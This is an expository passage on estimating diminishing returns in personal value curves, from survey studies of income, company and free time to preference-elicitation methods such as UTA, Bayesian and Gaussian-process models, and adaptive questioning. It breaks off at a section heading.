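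Time with family may include hours in the same room without talking. Kushlev and colleagues therefore turned to about 10,400 people in the American Time Use Survey, who had listed their previous day's activities, and counted only the time when socialising was the main activity. Daily happiness stopped rising at about two and a half hours. This strict measure leaves out conversation over dinner or at work. By this definition, nearly two thirds of respondents had no socialising time, and only 9 per cent had more than about two and a half hours. *Nonlinear effect of social interaction quantity on psychological well-being* also found that the benefits became nearly negligible after a moderate number of interactions, though they didn't turn negative.

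All these effects are small. Five hours of company are associated with a ladder score about half a point higher, and the piecewise curve accounts for 1.3 per cent of the variation in ladder scores. One day is a poor guide to a person's usual social life, which probably weakens the relationship and may obscure its shape.

### Free time

Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time is Linked to Lower Subjective* *Well-Being*, analysed two American surveys with a quadratic curve:

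v(x) = bx − cx², with η = 2cx / (b − 2cx)

The curve peaks at x = b/2c, where marginal value is zero, and then falls. Its η is 0 when free time is zero and grows without limit as free time approaches the peak.

The first survey asked 13,639 working people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 4 and say how much free time they had on working days. With time in hours, the estimates were b = 0.044 and c = 0.003, so η was about 0.2 at one hour, 0.4 at two hours and 1.2 at four, and satisfaction peaked at about seven hours. To check whether a few extreme answers had produced the bend, Sharif and colleagues removed 108 people who reported more than about nine hours. The bend remained, but c rose from 0.003 to 0.010. The direction of the result is therefore robust, but its size depends heavily on fewer than 1% of respondents.

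In the second survey, the American Time Use Survey, 21,736 people described the previous day and placed their lives on the 0-to-10 ladder. The researchers asked a separate group of 500 people which activities count as free time, and counted only those that at least 90 per cent accepted. The estimates were b = 0.027 and c = 0.004, which put the peak at about 3.4 hours.

Sharif and colleagues also fitted two straight lines to each survey. Among the workers, satisfaction rose up to two hours of free time and then stayed flat. In the time-use survey, it rose up to 3.4 hours and then fell by 0.04 points for each further hour. They suggest that the workers' line didn't fall because only 3.5 per cent of them had more than five hours, compared with 48 per cent of the time-use sample.

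Both fits put the peak in the same place, but they differ on its height. In the time-use survey, going from no free time to 3.4 hours raises the ladder score by about 0.05 points on the quadratic curve and by 0.23 points on the straight line. A quadratic curve is symmetric about its peak, so the many people with a lot of free time influence its estimate for people with almost none. The two lines are therefore better for estimating the value of the first free hour.

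Well-being peaked at a certain amount of time alone, but rose steadily with social time, by 0.033 points an hour with no significant bend. Sharif and colleagues conclude that more social time is better. That seems to contradict the joint at two and a half hours that Kushlev and colleagues found in the same survey, although one team used the ladder and the other used daily happiness. The two results may be compatible, because the confidence interval for the bend in social time runs from −0.008 to 0.002, which includes both a straight line and a curve twice as bent as the one for free time as a whole.

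### What a plateau means when a day has 24 hours

An extra hour with friends has to come from sleep, work or time alone. If the analysis doesn't control for those uses of time, the estimated slope is the marginal value of company minus the marginal value of the activity it replaced. A plateau at five hours then means that the fifth hour of company is worth about as much as the hour it replaced, so it may still be very valuable.

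The earlier division of 100 hours between friendship and leisure shows how a plateau can mislead. With logarithmic curves weighted 0.6 for friendship and 0.4 for leisure, total value is 3.85 when friendship gets 40 hours, 3.93 when it gets 60 and 3.83 when it gets 80. The value of friendship itself keeps rising all the way to 100 hours, but total value peaks at 60 because each added hour of friendship takes an hour from leisure. A researcher who plotted well-being against hours of friendship would find this peak and might wrongly report that people can have too much friendship.

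Kushlev and colleagues distinguish a fall in the satisfaction that social time itself brings from a limit on how much one part of life can add to the whole. For example, someone with an abundant social life might be less satisfied than a friend who also has a career, hobbies and meditation. Only the first is diminishing returns in the sense of a value curve. The same doubt applies to free time, because people with many free hours often have no job. Sharif and colleagues found the bend in the curve among workers and non-workers separately, and also after removing the unemployed, so joblessness doesn't explain all of it. But those checks don't control for how people spend the rest of the day.

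The combined curve may be the useful one for someone deciding how to spend a day, if their alternatives resemble those of the people surveyed. It shouldn't go into an additive model with a separate curve for leisure, because that would count lost leisure twice.

### Cause, comparison and adaptation

A cheerful person may earn more and attract more friends, which would make the curve steeper even if money and company had no benefit. If cheerfulness matters more at some amounts of income or company than at others, it also changes how the curve bends. Panel surveys help because they let researchers compare the same person in different years. When Layard and colleagues did this, the estimated effect of log income fell from 0.55 to 0.36 in Germany and from 0.35 to 0.25 in Britain. Part of the fall is probably due to errors in reported income, which distort the estimate more when researchers look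 only at changes.

The panel data give less support for the curvature than for the effect of income itself. Layard and colleagues tested whether returns diminish faster than a logarithm implies by adding the square of log income to the equation. When they compared the same people over time, the squared term was clearly negative in Britain (t = 3.5) but far from significant in Germany (t = 0.1). Diminishing returns to income for the same person are therefore well supported, but the evidence that η is above 1 comes mainly from the British data.

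People also compare their incomes with those of others. *Income and Well-Being* (Yu and Chen, 2016) studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties and found that both absolute and relative income reduced negative emotion, while only relative income improved positive emotion. Layard and colleagues compared people within the same country and year, so their curve includes any pleasure in being ahead of others. It can describe the effect of one person's raise, but if everyone's income doubles, nobody gets ahead and the gain may be smaller.

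Survey estimates depend on how long people have had to adapt. Someone who goes from one free evening a week to four may be delighted for a month and then get used to it. A survey soon after the change includes that delight, while a survey of people who have long had four free evenings measures what is left after they adapt. Layard and colleagues found no significant effect of recent income changes in their two panels after controlling for the level of income, which suggests that their curve describes fairly lasting effects. The time-use studies relate one day's hours to a rating of the person's whole life, and can't separate lasting effects from temporary ones.

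Sharif and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people imagined having different amounts of free time. Too little lowered well-being by causing stress, and too much lowered it by making people feel unproductive. Because the researchers set the amounts, the participants' personalities can't explain the result, but the experiments measured how people expect free time to affect them, not how it actually does.

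### Choosing between described lives

In a choice survey, the researcher varies several components at once and asks which of two described lives the person would prefer. The usual model gives the probability of choosing life A over life B as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

where the value of each life is

V = k₁ (x₁^(1−η₁) − 1) / (1 − η₁) + k₂ (x₂^(1−η₂) − 1) / (1 − η₂) + …

If the two lives are equally good, half of the respondents choose each. If A is better by one unit, 73 per cent choose it. The researcher looks for the values of k and η that best predict the choices.

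Suppose half of respondents would give up $200 a month to go from one free evening a week to two. The researcher then finds the amount that half would give up to go from two evenings to four. If a dollar has about the same value throughout, the second amount is 2^(1−η) times the first. An amount of $400 means η is 0, $283 means 0.5, and $200 means 1. It's safer to estimate a separate value for each number of evenings before fitting a formula, since a power curve would hide a ceiling or a peak.

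The calculation needs at least three different amounts of free time, and many choice surveys don't vary the amounts in this way. In 2014, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot used stated preferences to compare many aspects of well-being. Such surveys can show how much people value a small improvement in one aspect relative to another, given what they have now. But a marginal value at one point doesn't determine a curve. For example, the curves x/2, √(2x) and ln x all have a marginal value of 0.5 at two evenings a week, but at eight evenings' worth of free time their marginal values are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Combining answers from people who start with different amounts helps only if they share a curve, which brings back the problem of comparing different people.

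When researchers assign the described amounts at random, personality and circumstances no longer confound the results. But respondents must predict what a life would be like. Layard and colleagues prefer reports of experience for this reason, citing Kahneman's finding that such predictions are often wrong. The curves also describe trade-offs, so they measure strength of preference only under difference independence. A further difficulty with surveys of what people would pay to protect nature or save lives is that the amounts are unfamiliar.

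### Putting different components into income

Equivalent-income studies use either kind of survey to express a person's overall situation as one amount of money. A person's equivalent income is the income that would leave them as well off as they are now if they had good health and other fixed reference conditions. To allow for diminishing returns, researchers can use the Box-Cox transformation, (x^λ − 1)/λ, and estimate λ from the data. This is the power family with λ = 1 − η.

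An error in the income curve can have large effects here. In the first survey that Sharif and colleagues analysed, satisfaction rises by 0.047 when the logarithm of a respondent's income rises by 1, and married people are 0.293 more satisfied than others. If both figures were causal effects, being married would be worth as much as multiplying one's income by about 500. But the survey measured the respondent's own income, not the household's, and satisfied people may be more likely to marry, so neither coefficient is fit for this purpose. If η is above 1, the value of income also has an upper limit, so there may be no amount of money that makes up for a large loss of health.

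### Health and length of life

Satisfaction surveys can't measure the value of additional years of life, because respondents rate the life they have now. The surveys can include health, but usually in categories such as "good" or "poor", and someone has to decide how far apart those categories are. The shape of a curve for health would depend on that decision.

Questions about trade-offs give better estimates of these curves. Kushlev and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Diener, Ng and Tov in which people imagined a life of 90 years and said how many they would give up for a fixed amount of social time each day. They would give up almost 22 years for two hours a day and 18.9 for eight. Since longer lives are better, eight hours must have been worth less to them than two, whatever the curve for years looks like. If the values of social time and length of life add together, eight hours were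 worth about 86 per cent as much as two when every year counts equally, and 85 per cent when the value of a life follows the square root of its length. The curve for years makes little difference here because both answers give up much the same years of life.

Discounting matters much more when the question is about years of life themselves. The thirtieth additional year is also thirty years away, so people may value it less simply because it comes later. Suppose someone considers every year equally good when it arrives but discounts the future at 3 per cent a year. The value of T more years is then proportional to 1 − e^(−0.03T), which is the saturating exponential. Over a range of 40 years, the midvalue point is 14.3 years, compared with 20 without discounting. Researchers therefore can't tell from an answer of 14.3 whether the person thinks later years are less good when they arrive or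 just discounts them. To separate the two, they have to measure discounting on its own, or vary when the years occur as well as their number.

The studies of health and life-years discussed so far used small samples. For example, Lipman and colleagues questioned 99 students, and Stalmeier and Bezembinder asked a handful of people to judge migraine. These studies show how to measure curvature but do not establish a figure for a population.

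### An average curve may belong to nobody

Suppose each person values every free hour equally up to some limit and gets nothing from more. If that limit is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 10 hours, then 70 per cent of people still gain from another hour at 3 hours, and 20 per cent do at 8 hours. The average marginal value falls steadily, so the average curve is a smooth quadratic, with an η of 0.43 at 3 hours and 4 at 8 hours. Each individual's curve, however, rises in a straight line to that person's limit and is flat after it. A person who wants 9 free hours would give up far too many of them if they made choices using the average curve.

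Layard and colleagues compared η between groups and found estimates from 1.13 for people with less education to 1.44 for those who had never married. Every interval included 1.26. They note that this doesn't rule out differences between individuals within a group. Following the same people over time removes fixed differences in happiness between them, but the resulting curve still averages everyone's changes.

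Evidence on social time suggests that the gap can be real. Kushlev and colleagues questioned 168 students five times a day for a week. The correlation between mood and the squared term that measures the bend was −0.26 when they compared students with one another, and −0.02, which wasn't significant, when they compared occasions for the same student. The second test was weak because each report recorded whether the student was socialising but not for how long. In a second sample of 174 students, who also reported on their lives in general, life satisfaction flattened as socialising increased but mood during the week didn't.

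A population estimate is therefore most useful as a starting point for questioning one person. If someone's answers about income imply an η of 0.2 or 4, the survey results are a good reason to ask again, but not to overrule that person's answers.

| Component | Method | Estimated shape | Range covered | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Life satisfaction in six surveys (Layard and colleagues) | η of 1.26, or about 1.2 with the larger scale correction | Ages 30–55, without the most extreme incomes | The curve includes comparison with others |
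| Income at high levels | Daily happiness (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers) | Logarithmic on average, flatter for the unhappiest fifth | Below and above $100,000 | The researchers didn't estimate the threshold |
| Company | Ladder score and daily experience (Kushlev and colleagues) | Rises for 2.5 to 5 hours a day, then flat | Hours on a single day | Company replaces other uses of time |
| Free time | Life satisfaction (Sharif and colleagues) | Rises for 2 to 3.4 hours a day, then flat or falling | Mostly under 5 hours for workers, wider in the time-use survey | A few people change the size of the bend |
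| Health and length of life | Trade-offs and choices between described lives | No single population figure | The lengths and conditions described | Discounting looks like diminishing returns |
| Several aspects of well-being | Stated preferences | Relative marginal values, and curves only with three or more amounts | Usually close to what people have now | People predict lives they haven't lived |

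## Learning the curves from choices and comparisons

A population curve may fit a particular person badly, and questions about increments take more effort than many people will give. Choosing between two whole options is easier. Given enough choices, a computer can search for value curves that would have led to them. Researchers call this preference learning. However, curves of very different shapes can fit the same choices, so it matters which options the person was offered.

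### Which choices reveal a shape

Suppose a person compares weeks that differ only in time spent with friends and time spent outdoors, each of which can be 0, 4 or 8 hours. The pair (4, 0) means four hours with friends and none outdoors. Assume the additive model holds and each value curve runs from 0 at no hours to 1 at eight. Let a be the value of four hours on the friendship curve and b the value of four hours on the outdoor curve.

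The person gives three answers:

- (8, 0) and (0, 8) are equally good, so the weights are equal.
- (4, 4) is better than (8, 0), so a + b is more than 1.
- (4, 0) is better than (0, 4), so a is more than b.

If two numbers add up to more than 1, the larger must be above one half. So a is above one half, which means the first four hours with friends are worth more than the next four, and time with friends has diminishing returns over this range. The curve for time outdoors could have any shape, since b could be 0.9 or 0.2.

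Further choices among the same nine weeks can't determine b. Preferring (4, 8) to (8, 4) only shows again that a is greater than b, and the opposite preference would mean the additive model is wrong. Preferring (8, 0) to (4, 0) shows only that more is better.

Adding a new amount solves the problem. Suppose 2 hours with friends are exactly as good as 4 hours outdoors, so each is worth b. A week with both, (2, 4), is then worth 2b, while a week with 8 hours outdoors and none with friends, (0, 8), is worth 1. If the person prefers the second week, b is below one half and time outdoors has increasing returns, perhaps because travel uses up most of a short outing.

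As in choice surveys, the options have to include at least three amounts of a component. People also have to trade the differences between those amounts against something else they value, which everyday purchases often don't require. If every large flat on the market is also expensive, a buyer's choices reveal little about the curve for either size or price.

### Fitting curves by linear programming

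In the early 1980s, Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos introduced UTA, from the French for "additive utilities", which infers value curves from a person's ranking of a few options. It has since become a family of methods. The analyst divides each component's range into stretches and treats the slope of each stretch as an unknown. Dias, Oliveira and Sarabando, in *Choice-based preference disaggregation concerning vehicle technologies*, adapt the method to choices. Every choice becomes an inequality:

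V(chosen option) − V(rejected option) + z ≥ 0.001

V is the total value, from 0 to 1, and z is an error that can't be negative. Linear programming finds the slopes that minimize the sum of the errors. When a person's choices contradict each other, some errors have to be above zero, but the method still gives an answer.

Infinitely many pairs of curves fit the three answers about friends and the outdoors exactly, so the result depends on the rule for picking a pair. Dias and colleagues choose the pair whose flattest stretch is steepest, to avoid extreme curves. Other methods randomly sample the curves that fit, and analysts can then average the sample.

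| Rule | a, friends | b, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Make the flattest stretch as steep as possible | 0.502 | 0.50 |
| Average all pairs of curves that fit | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Average only the concave pairs that fit | 0.83 | 0.67 |

On a power curve, 0.502 corresponds to a curvature η of almost 0, and 0.83 to an η of 0.74. The person's answers are the same in each row, and only the rule differs.

The same problem occurred with real choices. Dias and colleagues interviewed 128 potential car buyers in Portugal. Each buyer answered 14 questions by choosing one of three cars, which differed in price, range, fuel cost and emissions. The researchers excluded 8 buyers who had picked a car that was no better than another on any attribute and worse on at least one. They then fitted four curves per person, with and without a rule that each curve had to be straight, concave, convex or S-shaped, and repeated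 both analyses with the flattest stretch made as steep as possible.

| Shape of the 480 curves | Any rising shape | Four typical shapes only | Any rising shape, flattest stretch steepened | Typical shapes, flattest stretch steepened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20% | 10% | 32% | 34% |
| Concave | 27% | 42% | 25% | 28% |
| Convex | 12% | 32% | 5% | 6% |
| S-shaped | 25% | 15% | 31% | 32% |
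| Other | 17% | – | 7% | – |

For price and other costs, "rising" means that value rises as the cost falls. The share of curves with diminishing returns throughout ranged from 25 to 42 per cent, and the share with increasing returns from 5 to 32 per cent. The fit to the choices wasn't enough to decide between these shapes. Limiting the shapes the curves could take changed nearly everyone's curves, but increased the error for only one of the 120 people. Fourteen choices were therefore far too few to establish how quickly value diminished for each buyer.

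A second task gave some outside evidence that less extreme curves were better guesses. The same buyers built their curves by answering midvalue and trade-off questions, then ranked six realistic cars and could change the order if they disagreed with it. On average, steepening the flattest stretch roughly halved the error in predicting this ranking, from 0.097 to 0.044 without the shape rule and from 0.085 to 0.044 with it. Even so, no method reproduced the full ranking for more than five of the 120 people.

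Some choices fitted no value curve. For example, 15 per cent of the buyers chose a €27,000 car over a €24,000 one when a third car was much more expensive, but reversed their choice when the €27,000 car was the most expensive of the three. Most of the other contradictions also suggested a reluctance to pick the most expensive car on offer. A value curve gives each price the same value whatever else is for sale, so it cannot reproduce this behaviour.

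### Keeping every curve that fits

Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco and colleagues introduced in 2008, considers every set of curves that fits the answers instead of picking one. A preference is "necessary" if it holds for all of these sets, and "possible" if it holds for at least one. In the example, a preference for (4, 8) over (8, 4) is necessary. A preference for (2, 4) over (0, 8) is possible, and so is its opposite. Linear programming can also find the lowest and highest values that a point on a curve could have. In the example, these are 0.5 and 1 for a, and 0 and 1 for b.

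These ranges separate what the answers establish from what a tie-breaking rule adds, and they are more informative about the shape of a curve than any single fit. But they treat every answer as correct. If the person had said by mistake that (8, 0) was better than (4, 4), a + b would be less than 1. Since a is more than b, b would be below one half, and the method would imply that time outdoors must have increasing returns.

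An analyst who assumes that both curves are concave would catch this mistake, because concavity makes a and b each at least one half, so they can't add up to less than 1. But if the person's value for time outdoors really did rise faster as the hours increased, the analyst would mistake a correct answer for an error. The analyst would also learn nothing from the answer that (4, 4) is at least as good as (8, 0), because every pair of concave curves implies it. An analyst who wants to find out whether returns diminish therefore shouldn't assume concavity at the start.

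It is usually safer to assume only that the curves are monotone, meaning that more is never worse. This lets the analyst fill in values for amounts between those in the questions and notice when someone chooses less of everything. But it turns any decline into a plateau, so it would have hidden the fall in life satisfaction at high amounts of free time in the American time-use data.

Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, don't assume in advance whether each stretch of a curve rises or falls. The person sorts options into ordered categories, such as credit ratings, and the method allows for contradictory answers. Letting curves peak makes contradictions rarer but doesn't eliminate them. It also requires inferring the direction of each stretch from the person's answers, whereas a monotone model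 assumes it.

### Bayesian models of noisy choice

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every possible set of curves and updates these probabilities after each answer. Many such methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the logistic formula from the surveys of described lives to any two options. A choice that conflicts with a curve only makes that curve less probable, so one mistake can't rule out the person's true curve.

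How much each answer changes the estimates depends on how consistent the person's choices are assumed to be. Suppose that total value, V, runs from 0 to 1, the weights are equal, and every combination of a and b is equally likely at first. If the person then chooses (4, 0) over (0, 4), the probability that a is more than b rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. If V runs from 0 to 10 instead, which implies more consistent choices, the probability rises to 79 per cent. With linear programming, the same answer would have established that a is more than b.

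Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, scale total value from 0 to 1 and use the logistic formula with no separate term for consistency. Under this model, people would choose a phone contract that was best in every respect over one that was worst in every respect only 73 per cent of the time. This is a very cautious prediction, so the model will need many answers before any particular curve shape gets much weight.

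The starting probabilities can also include an assumption about shape that is easy to miss. Jiang and colleagues begin with all divisions of value among the stretches equally likely, which favours nearly straight curves more strongly as the number of stretches grows. If a component has only two stretches, the value at the middle of its range is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. But with 20 stretches, large and small steps tend to cancel out, so the starting probabilities for this value centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.11. A middle value of 0.83 is then three standard deviations above the average.

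An analyst can start by treating concave curves as more probable than others, and enough answers will correct this assumption if it is wrong. But if the analyst gives all other curves a probability of zero, no number of answers can raise that probability.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process removes the need to choose stretches. It treats the values at any set of amounts as jointly normal random variables, and a formula called the kernel determines how closely they are related. One common kernel gives the values at two amounts a distance d apart a correlation of

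e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ controls how smooth the curve is. If ℓ is 4 hours, the values at 0 and 4 hours have a correlation of 0.61, so learning one helps a good deal in estimating the other. If ℓ is 1 hour, the correlation is almost zero. A long length scale suits a logarithmic curve over most of its range, but it blurs the sharp bend in the curve for a good that a person can suddenly have enough of.

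An ordinary Gaussian process doesn't require the curve to rise or bend in any particular direction, so it can find peaks and increasing returns. With few answers, however, it may also produce a dip unsupported by the data. Applied to whole options, it learns a surface that allows for complementarity but doesn't provide separate value curves. To get separate curves, the analyst has to define the surface as a sum of processes, one for each component.

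In 2018, Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues used Gaussian processes to help people choose among plans with several objectives. They asked people to choose between pairs of options, rank them or group them, and people preferred ranking. The model performed better when the researchers built in the assumption that more of each objective is better. They did this partly by adding imaginary comparisons with the best and worst possible results, which made the model favour rising curves without requiring them.

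LILO, which Kobalczyk and colleagues presented in 2026, adds a language model that turns a person's free-form comments into pairwise preferences. A Gaussian process learns from these preferences, and a separate procedure uses the result to choose the next experiment. Comments can carry more information than a choice between two options, but the language model may misinterpret them before the curve-fitting begins.

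### Blank cards

In the deck-of-cards method, a person ranks a few options and puts blank cards between neighbouring ones, with more cards for a larger difference. An ordinary ranking would show only the order. Suppose someone ranks (8, 0) above (4, 0) and (4, 0) above (0, 4), with one card in the first gap and five in the second. If the cards reflect the differences in value, the value of (4, 0) is much closer to that of (8, 0) than to that of (0, 4).

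*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) fits a Bayesian model to the card counts, which it treats as noisy. The model estimates how large a difference each number of cards represents, so each extra card needn't add the same amount. People can give their answers over several short sessions.

All the results on the method's accuracy come from simulated respondents. Grillo and Zappalà varied the number of options and components, the number and length of the sessions, and the share of inconsistent answers, which gave 768 combinations. They ran each combination with 20 different sets of options and value curves. The simulated curves were exponential, some with strongly diminishing and some with strongly increasing returns, while the fitted curves consisted of three straight segments.

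On average, the version that returns one best-fitting set of curves ordered 84.6 per cent of pairs of options correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent without the cards. The cards helped more with identifying the best option, raising accuracy from 46.9 to 50.2 per cent. After a single session, the new method ordered 79.2 per cent of pairs correctly, while an older linear-programming version ordered 75.0 per cent correctly. Overall accuracy was still 82 per cent with the most inconsistent respondents, compared with 87 per cent with perfectly consistent ones.

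The fully Bayesian version ordered only 80.5 per cent of pairs correctly, but the scoring partly explains this lower result. If the evidence gives one order of two options a 70 per cent chance of being right, a method that always reports the more likely order scores 0.70 on average. A method that reports that order in 70 per cent of its samples and the opposite order in the rest scores 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, even though it describes the uncertainty correctly.

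These scores concern rankings, and Grillo and Zappalà averaged them over all the simulated shapes, so they don't measure how accurately the method recovers the shape of a curve. That accuracy appears to depend on the shape. On a saturating exponential whose scale r is half the range, three straight stretches of equal length that meet the true curve at every joint miss it elsewhere by at most about 0.05. When r is a tenth of the range, the largest gap is 0.35. A model with three equal stretches will therefore miss a very early ceiling, however many choices it is fitted to.

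### How curvature can reverse a ranking

Grillo and Zappalà illustrate their method with the health services of Italian regions, which have official scores for prevention, primary care and hospital care. They use example preferences rather than survey results. When the curves are straight lines and there are three sessions of answers, Emilia-Romagna comes third with 94.10 points and the province of Trento fourth with 93.58.

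| | Prevention | Primary care | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emilia-Romagna | 97 | 89 | 92 |
| Trento | 98 | 83 | 97 |
| Estimated weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Emilia-Romagna leads only because of its six extra points for primary care, which are worth 6 × 0.29, or about 1.7 points in total. If diminishing returns made each primary care point near the top of the scale worth 30 per cent less than on a straight line, this advantage would shrink by about 0.5 and Trento would catch up, and with any larger reduction Trento would lead.

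Even with straight curves, the fully Bayesian version gives a probability of only 56.5 per cent that Emilia-Romagna is the better of the two regions. It also gives a range of 0.11 to 0.88 for the weight of prevention, so the order of the regions is uncertain.

### Response times and attention

How long a person takes to choose can also indicate how much better one option is. In the simplest version of the model that Jiang and colleagues use, the average response time is

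e^(−c₂ − c₁|V(A) − V(B)|)

where c₂ reflects how fast the person is generally and c₁ how much the difference in value affects their speed. If c₁ is positive, quick choices indicate large differences. In the example, an immediate choice of (4, 0) over (0, 4) would suggest that a is well above b, whereas a slow one would suggest that they are close.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 30 students in China. Each student chose between phone contracts 30 times while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each of six attributes. The model learned from 80 per cent of each student's choices and predicted the rest. The researchers report that models matched the students' preferences better when they used response times and attention as well as choices. Predicting choices that weren't used in the fitting is a demanding test, but there were only six of these per student. The researchers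 also compared nine versions of their model with the one that used choices alone. With so few choices and so many comparisons, part of the best version's advantage may be due to chance.

Response times are a noisy guide. They ranged from 1 to 110 seconds, with an average of 28.6, and a student may pause because a table is hard to read.

Attention is even harder to interpret. The model assumes that people spend less time on an attribute when the two contracts differ more in value on it. The researchers interpret the long time people spent looking at the monthly fee, 4.4 seconds on average, as a sign of its importance. But a more important attribute generally produces larger differences in value, so under the model people should generally spend less time on it. The model also uses the same c₁ and c₂ for attention and response time, although the two may well behave differently. Until studies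 separate these effects, response times are more promising than attention for measuring curvature.

### Choosing the next question

An analyst needs fewer questions when each answer can determine the next one. A good question divides the remaining possibilities roughly in half. With equal weights, the possible pairs of a and b form a square. Comparing (4, 4) with (8, 0) cuts this square in half along one diagonal, and comparing (4, 0) with (0, 4) halves what is left along the other. The remaining triangle is widest in the direction of b, so the next question should test whether b is above one half.

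Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, generalise this geometry to curves with many stretches. The possible increments along the curve form a polyhedron, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. At each step, the method finds the solid's centre and longest axis, then constructs a choice between a guaranteed amount and a gamble that divides the solid across that axis. It discards the part that doesn't fit the person's answer, and the centre of what remains is the best current estimate.

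The method's only assumption about the curve's shape is that utility never falls as the amount increases, so it is suitable for finding out whether returns diminish at all. As in the example, the existing amounts may not allow the most useful question, so the method adds the amounts in each new question to the joints of the curve. Its computer tests can't show how it would perform with people who make mistakes, because it assumes that every answer follows expected utility exactly.

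In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) ask people to choose between a guaranteed amount of a good and a gamble. They pick the amount whose utility is most uncertain and set the gamble's probability at the midpoint of that utility's possible range. Suppose free time runs from 0 to 8 hours a day and its utility from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the utility curve is concave and never more than four times as steep as a straight line between its endpoints. The range is then widest at 2 hours, where utility could be anything from 0.25 to 1. The first question is whether the person would prefer 2 hours for certain or a 62.5 per cent chance of 8 hours and otherwise none.

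If the person takes the gamble, the utility of 2 hours is at most 0.625. Because the curve is concave, it then can't reach 1 before 3.2 hours. The range of possible utilities is now widest at 3.2 hours, from 0.4 to 1, so the next question offers a choice between a certain 3.2 hours and a 70 per cent chance of 8. If the person instead takes the certain 2 hours, the next question offers the same 2 hours against a higher chance of 8.

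Chen and colleagues prove that under moderate conditions this process eventually leads to the true utility function. In a computer test, it narrowed the set of possible functions much faster than choosing the certain amount at random, and faster than the polyhedral method. Their main version gains some of its speed by assuming concavity. If a person's true utility for 2 hours were 0.2, the estimate could never fall below 0.25, so the analyst would mistake increasing returns for a nearly straight line. Chen and colleagues also provide a version for S-shaped functions.

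Both of these methods measure utility under risk, so probability weighting can distort their results. Someone whose utility for 2 hours is 0.55 should take the 62.5 per cent gamble. If they treat that chance as only 50 per cent, they will choose the certain 2 hours, and the method will permanently discard their true curve. To measure value, an analyst could keep the halving rule but replace the gamble with an amount of another component whose value is already clear.

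Choosing each question only for what it reveals immediately can miss questions that make later ones more useful. Finding out that 2 hours with friends match 4 hours outdoors didn't determine b, but it made the decisive comparison between (2, 4) and (0, 8) possible. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, therefore plan several questions ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of questions and answers and concentrates on the promising ones. The method favours sequences with the largest expected total reduction in uncertainty. Because it has to update the curves for thousands of imagined answers, the researchers use an approximation that takes less than a second per update.

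In computational experiments on real and artificial data sets, the tree search reduced uncertainty more than simpler rules did with a limited number of questions. The method models choices as noisy, so it can recover from a mistaken answer. That makes it a better basis for questioning real people than methods that permanently discard curves, although an experiment with live respondents would be the proper test.

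### Language models as stand-in decision-makers

Experiments with people are slow, and nobody knows a real person's true curve. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) avoids both problems by using a language model to simulate the decision-maker. The tool being tested turns requests in ordinary language, such as lower costs without much worse service, into settings for optimisation software. The simulated decision-maker reviews each proposed solution and makes another request. A value function hidden from the tool then scores the solutions.

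The tool had to generate fewer solutions than established interactive methods did, but the quality of its solutions was less consistent. Additional rounds improved the results. When Ceyhan used the tool to assign food-delivery orders to couriers, it sometimes translated requests incorrectly.

The researcher chooses the hidden function, so this kind of test can show how well a method recovers a particular shape, but it provides no evidence that people's values have that shape. The stand-in's mistakes may also differ from human ones. The Portuguese car buyers avoided the most expensive car in each set, and a language model that follows a description of someone's preferences might never do so.

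LISTEN, a system from Jovine and colleagues (2026), also uses a language model, in this case to pick from a large set of options according to a written description of someone's preferences. One version learns a linear utility function, so it can't represent diminishing returns. Another runs a tournament between the options and doesn't need a formula.

Assuming straight lines can also limit which options a person sees. Suppose the only possible weeks, in hours spent on two goods, are (8, 0), (0, 8) and (3.9, 3.9). If the hours are weighted and the weights add up to 1, the balanced week always scores 3.9 and at least one of the others scores 4 or more. A person with diminishing returns may like the balanced week best, but software that searches only for the highest weighted sum will never offer it.

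## Testing answers about unfamiliar amounts

The methods described so far treat a person's answer as evidence, perhaps noisy, of what an amount is worth to them. This assumption is less safe when the amount is far outside the person's experience. Nobody has had two thousand friends, and hardly anyone has had a reason to compare a region with ten clean lakes to one with two hundred.

Economists face this problem in contingent valuation surveys. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* explains that respondents say how much they would pay, in higher prices or taxes, for a good that has no market. *Contingent Valuation*, an introduction to the method, gives an example in which people might offer an average of $25 to preserve water quality in one lake, $27 for ten lakes and $28 for two hundred. The next nine lakes would then be worth about 22 cents each, and the remaining 190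 about half a cent each.

Perhaps these people want a clean lake to exist somewhere and care very little about having more. Or perhaps they heard the word "lakes", felt that clean water deserved about $25, and barely noticed the number of lakes. Both explanations produce the same curve, but only the first would justify a government in stopping after a few lakes.

Suppose a person who is told about an amount x perceives it as m(x). Their answer then reflects v(m(x)) instead of v(x). If m(x) = x^k, the earlier rule for changing units gives the answers a curvature of 1 − k(1 − η), where η is the curvature of the person's real value curve. If someone values every lake equally (η = 0) and k is 0.1, ten times as many lakes feel like only 26 per cent more, and the answers have a curvature of 0.9. We can't separate k from η by collecting more answers of the same kind. The curvature doesn't look suspicious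 either, since a power curve through $25 for one lake and $27 for ten has a curvature of 0.97, close to the value of 1 for the logarithmic curve that economists often assume for income.

### Orderly answers from arbitrary starting points

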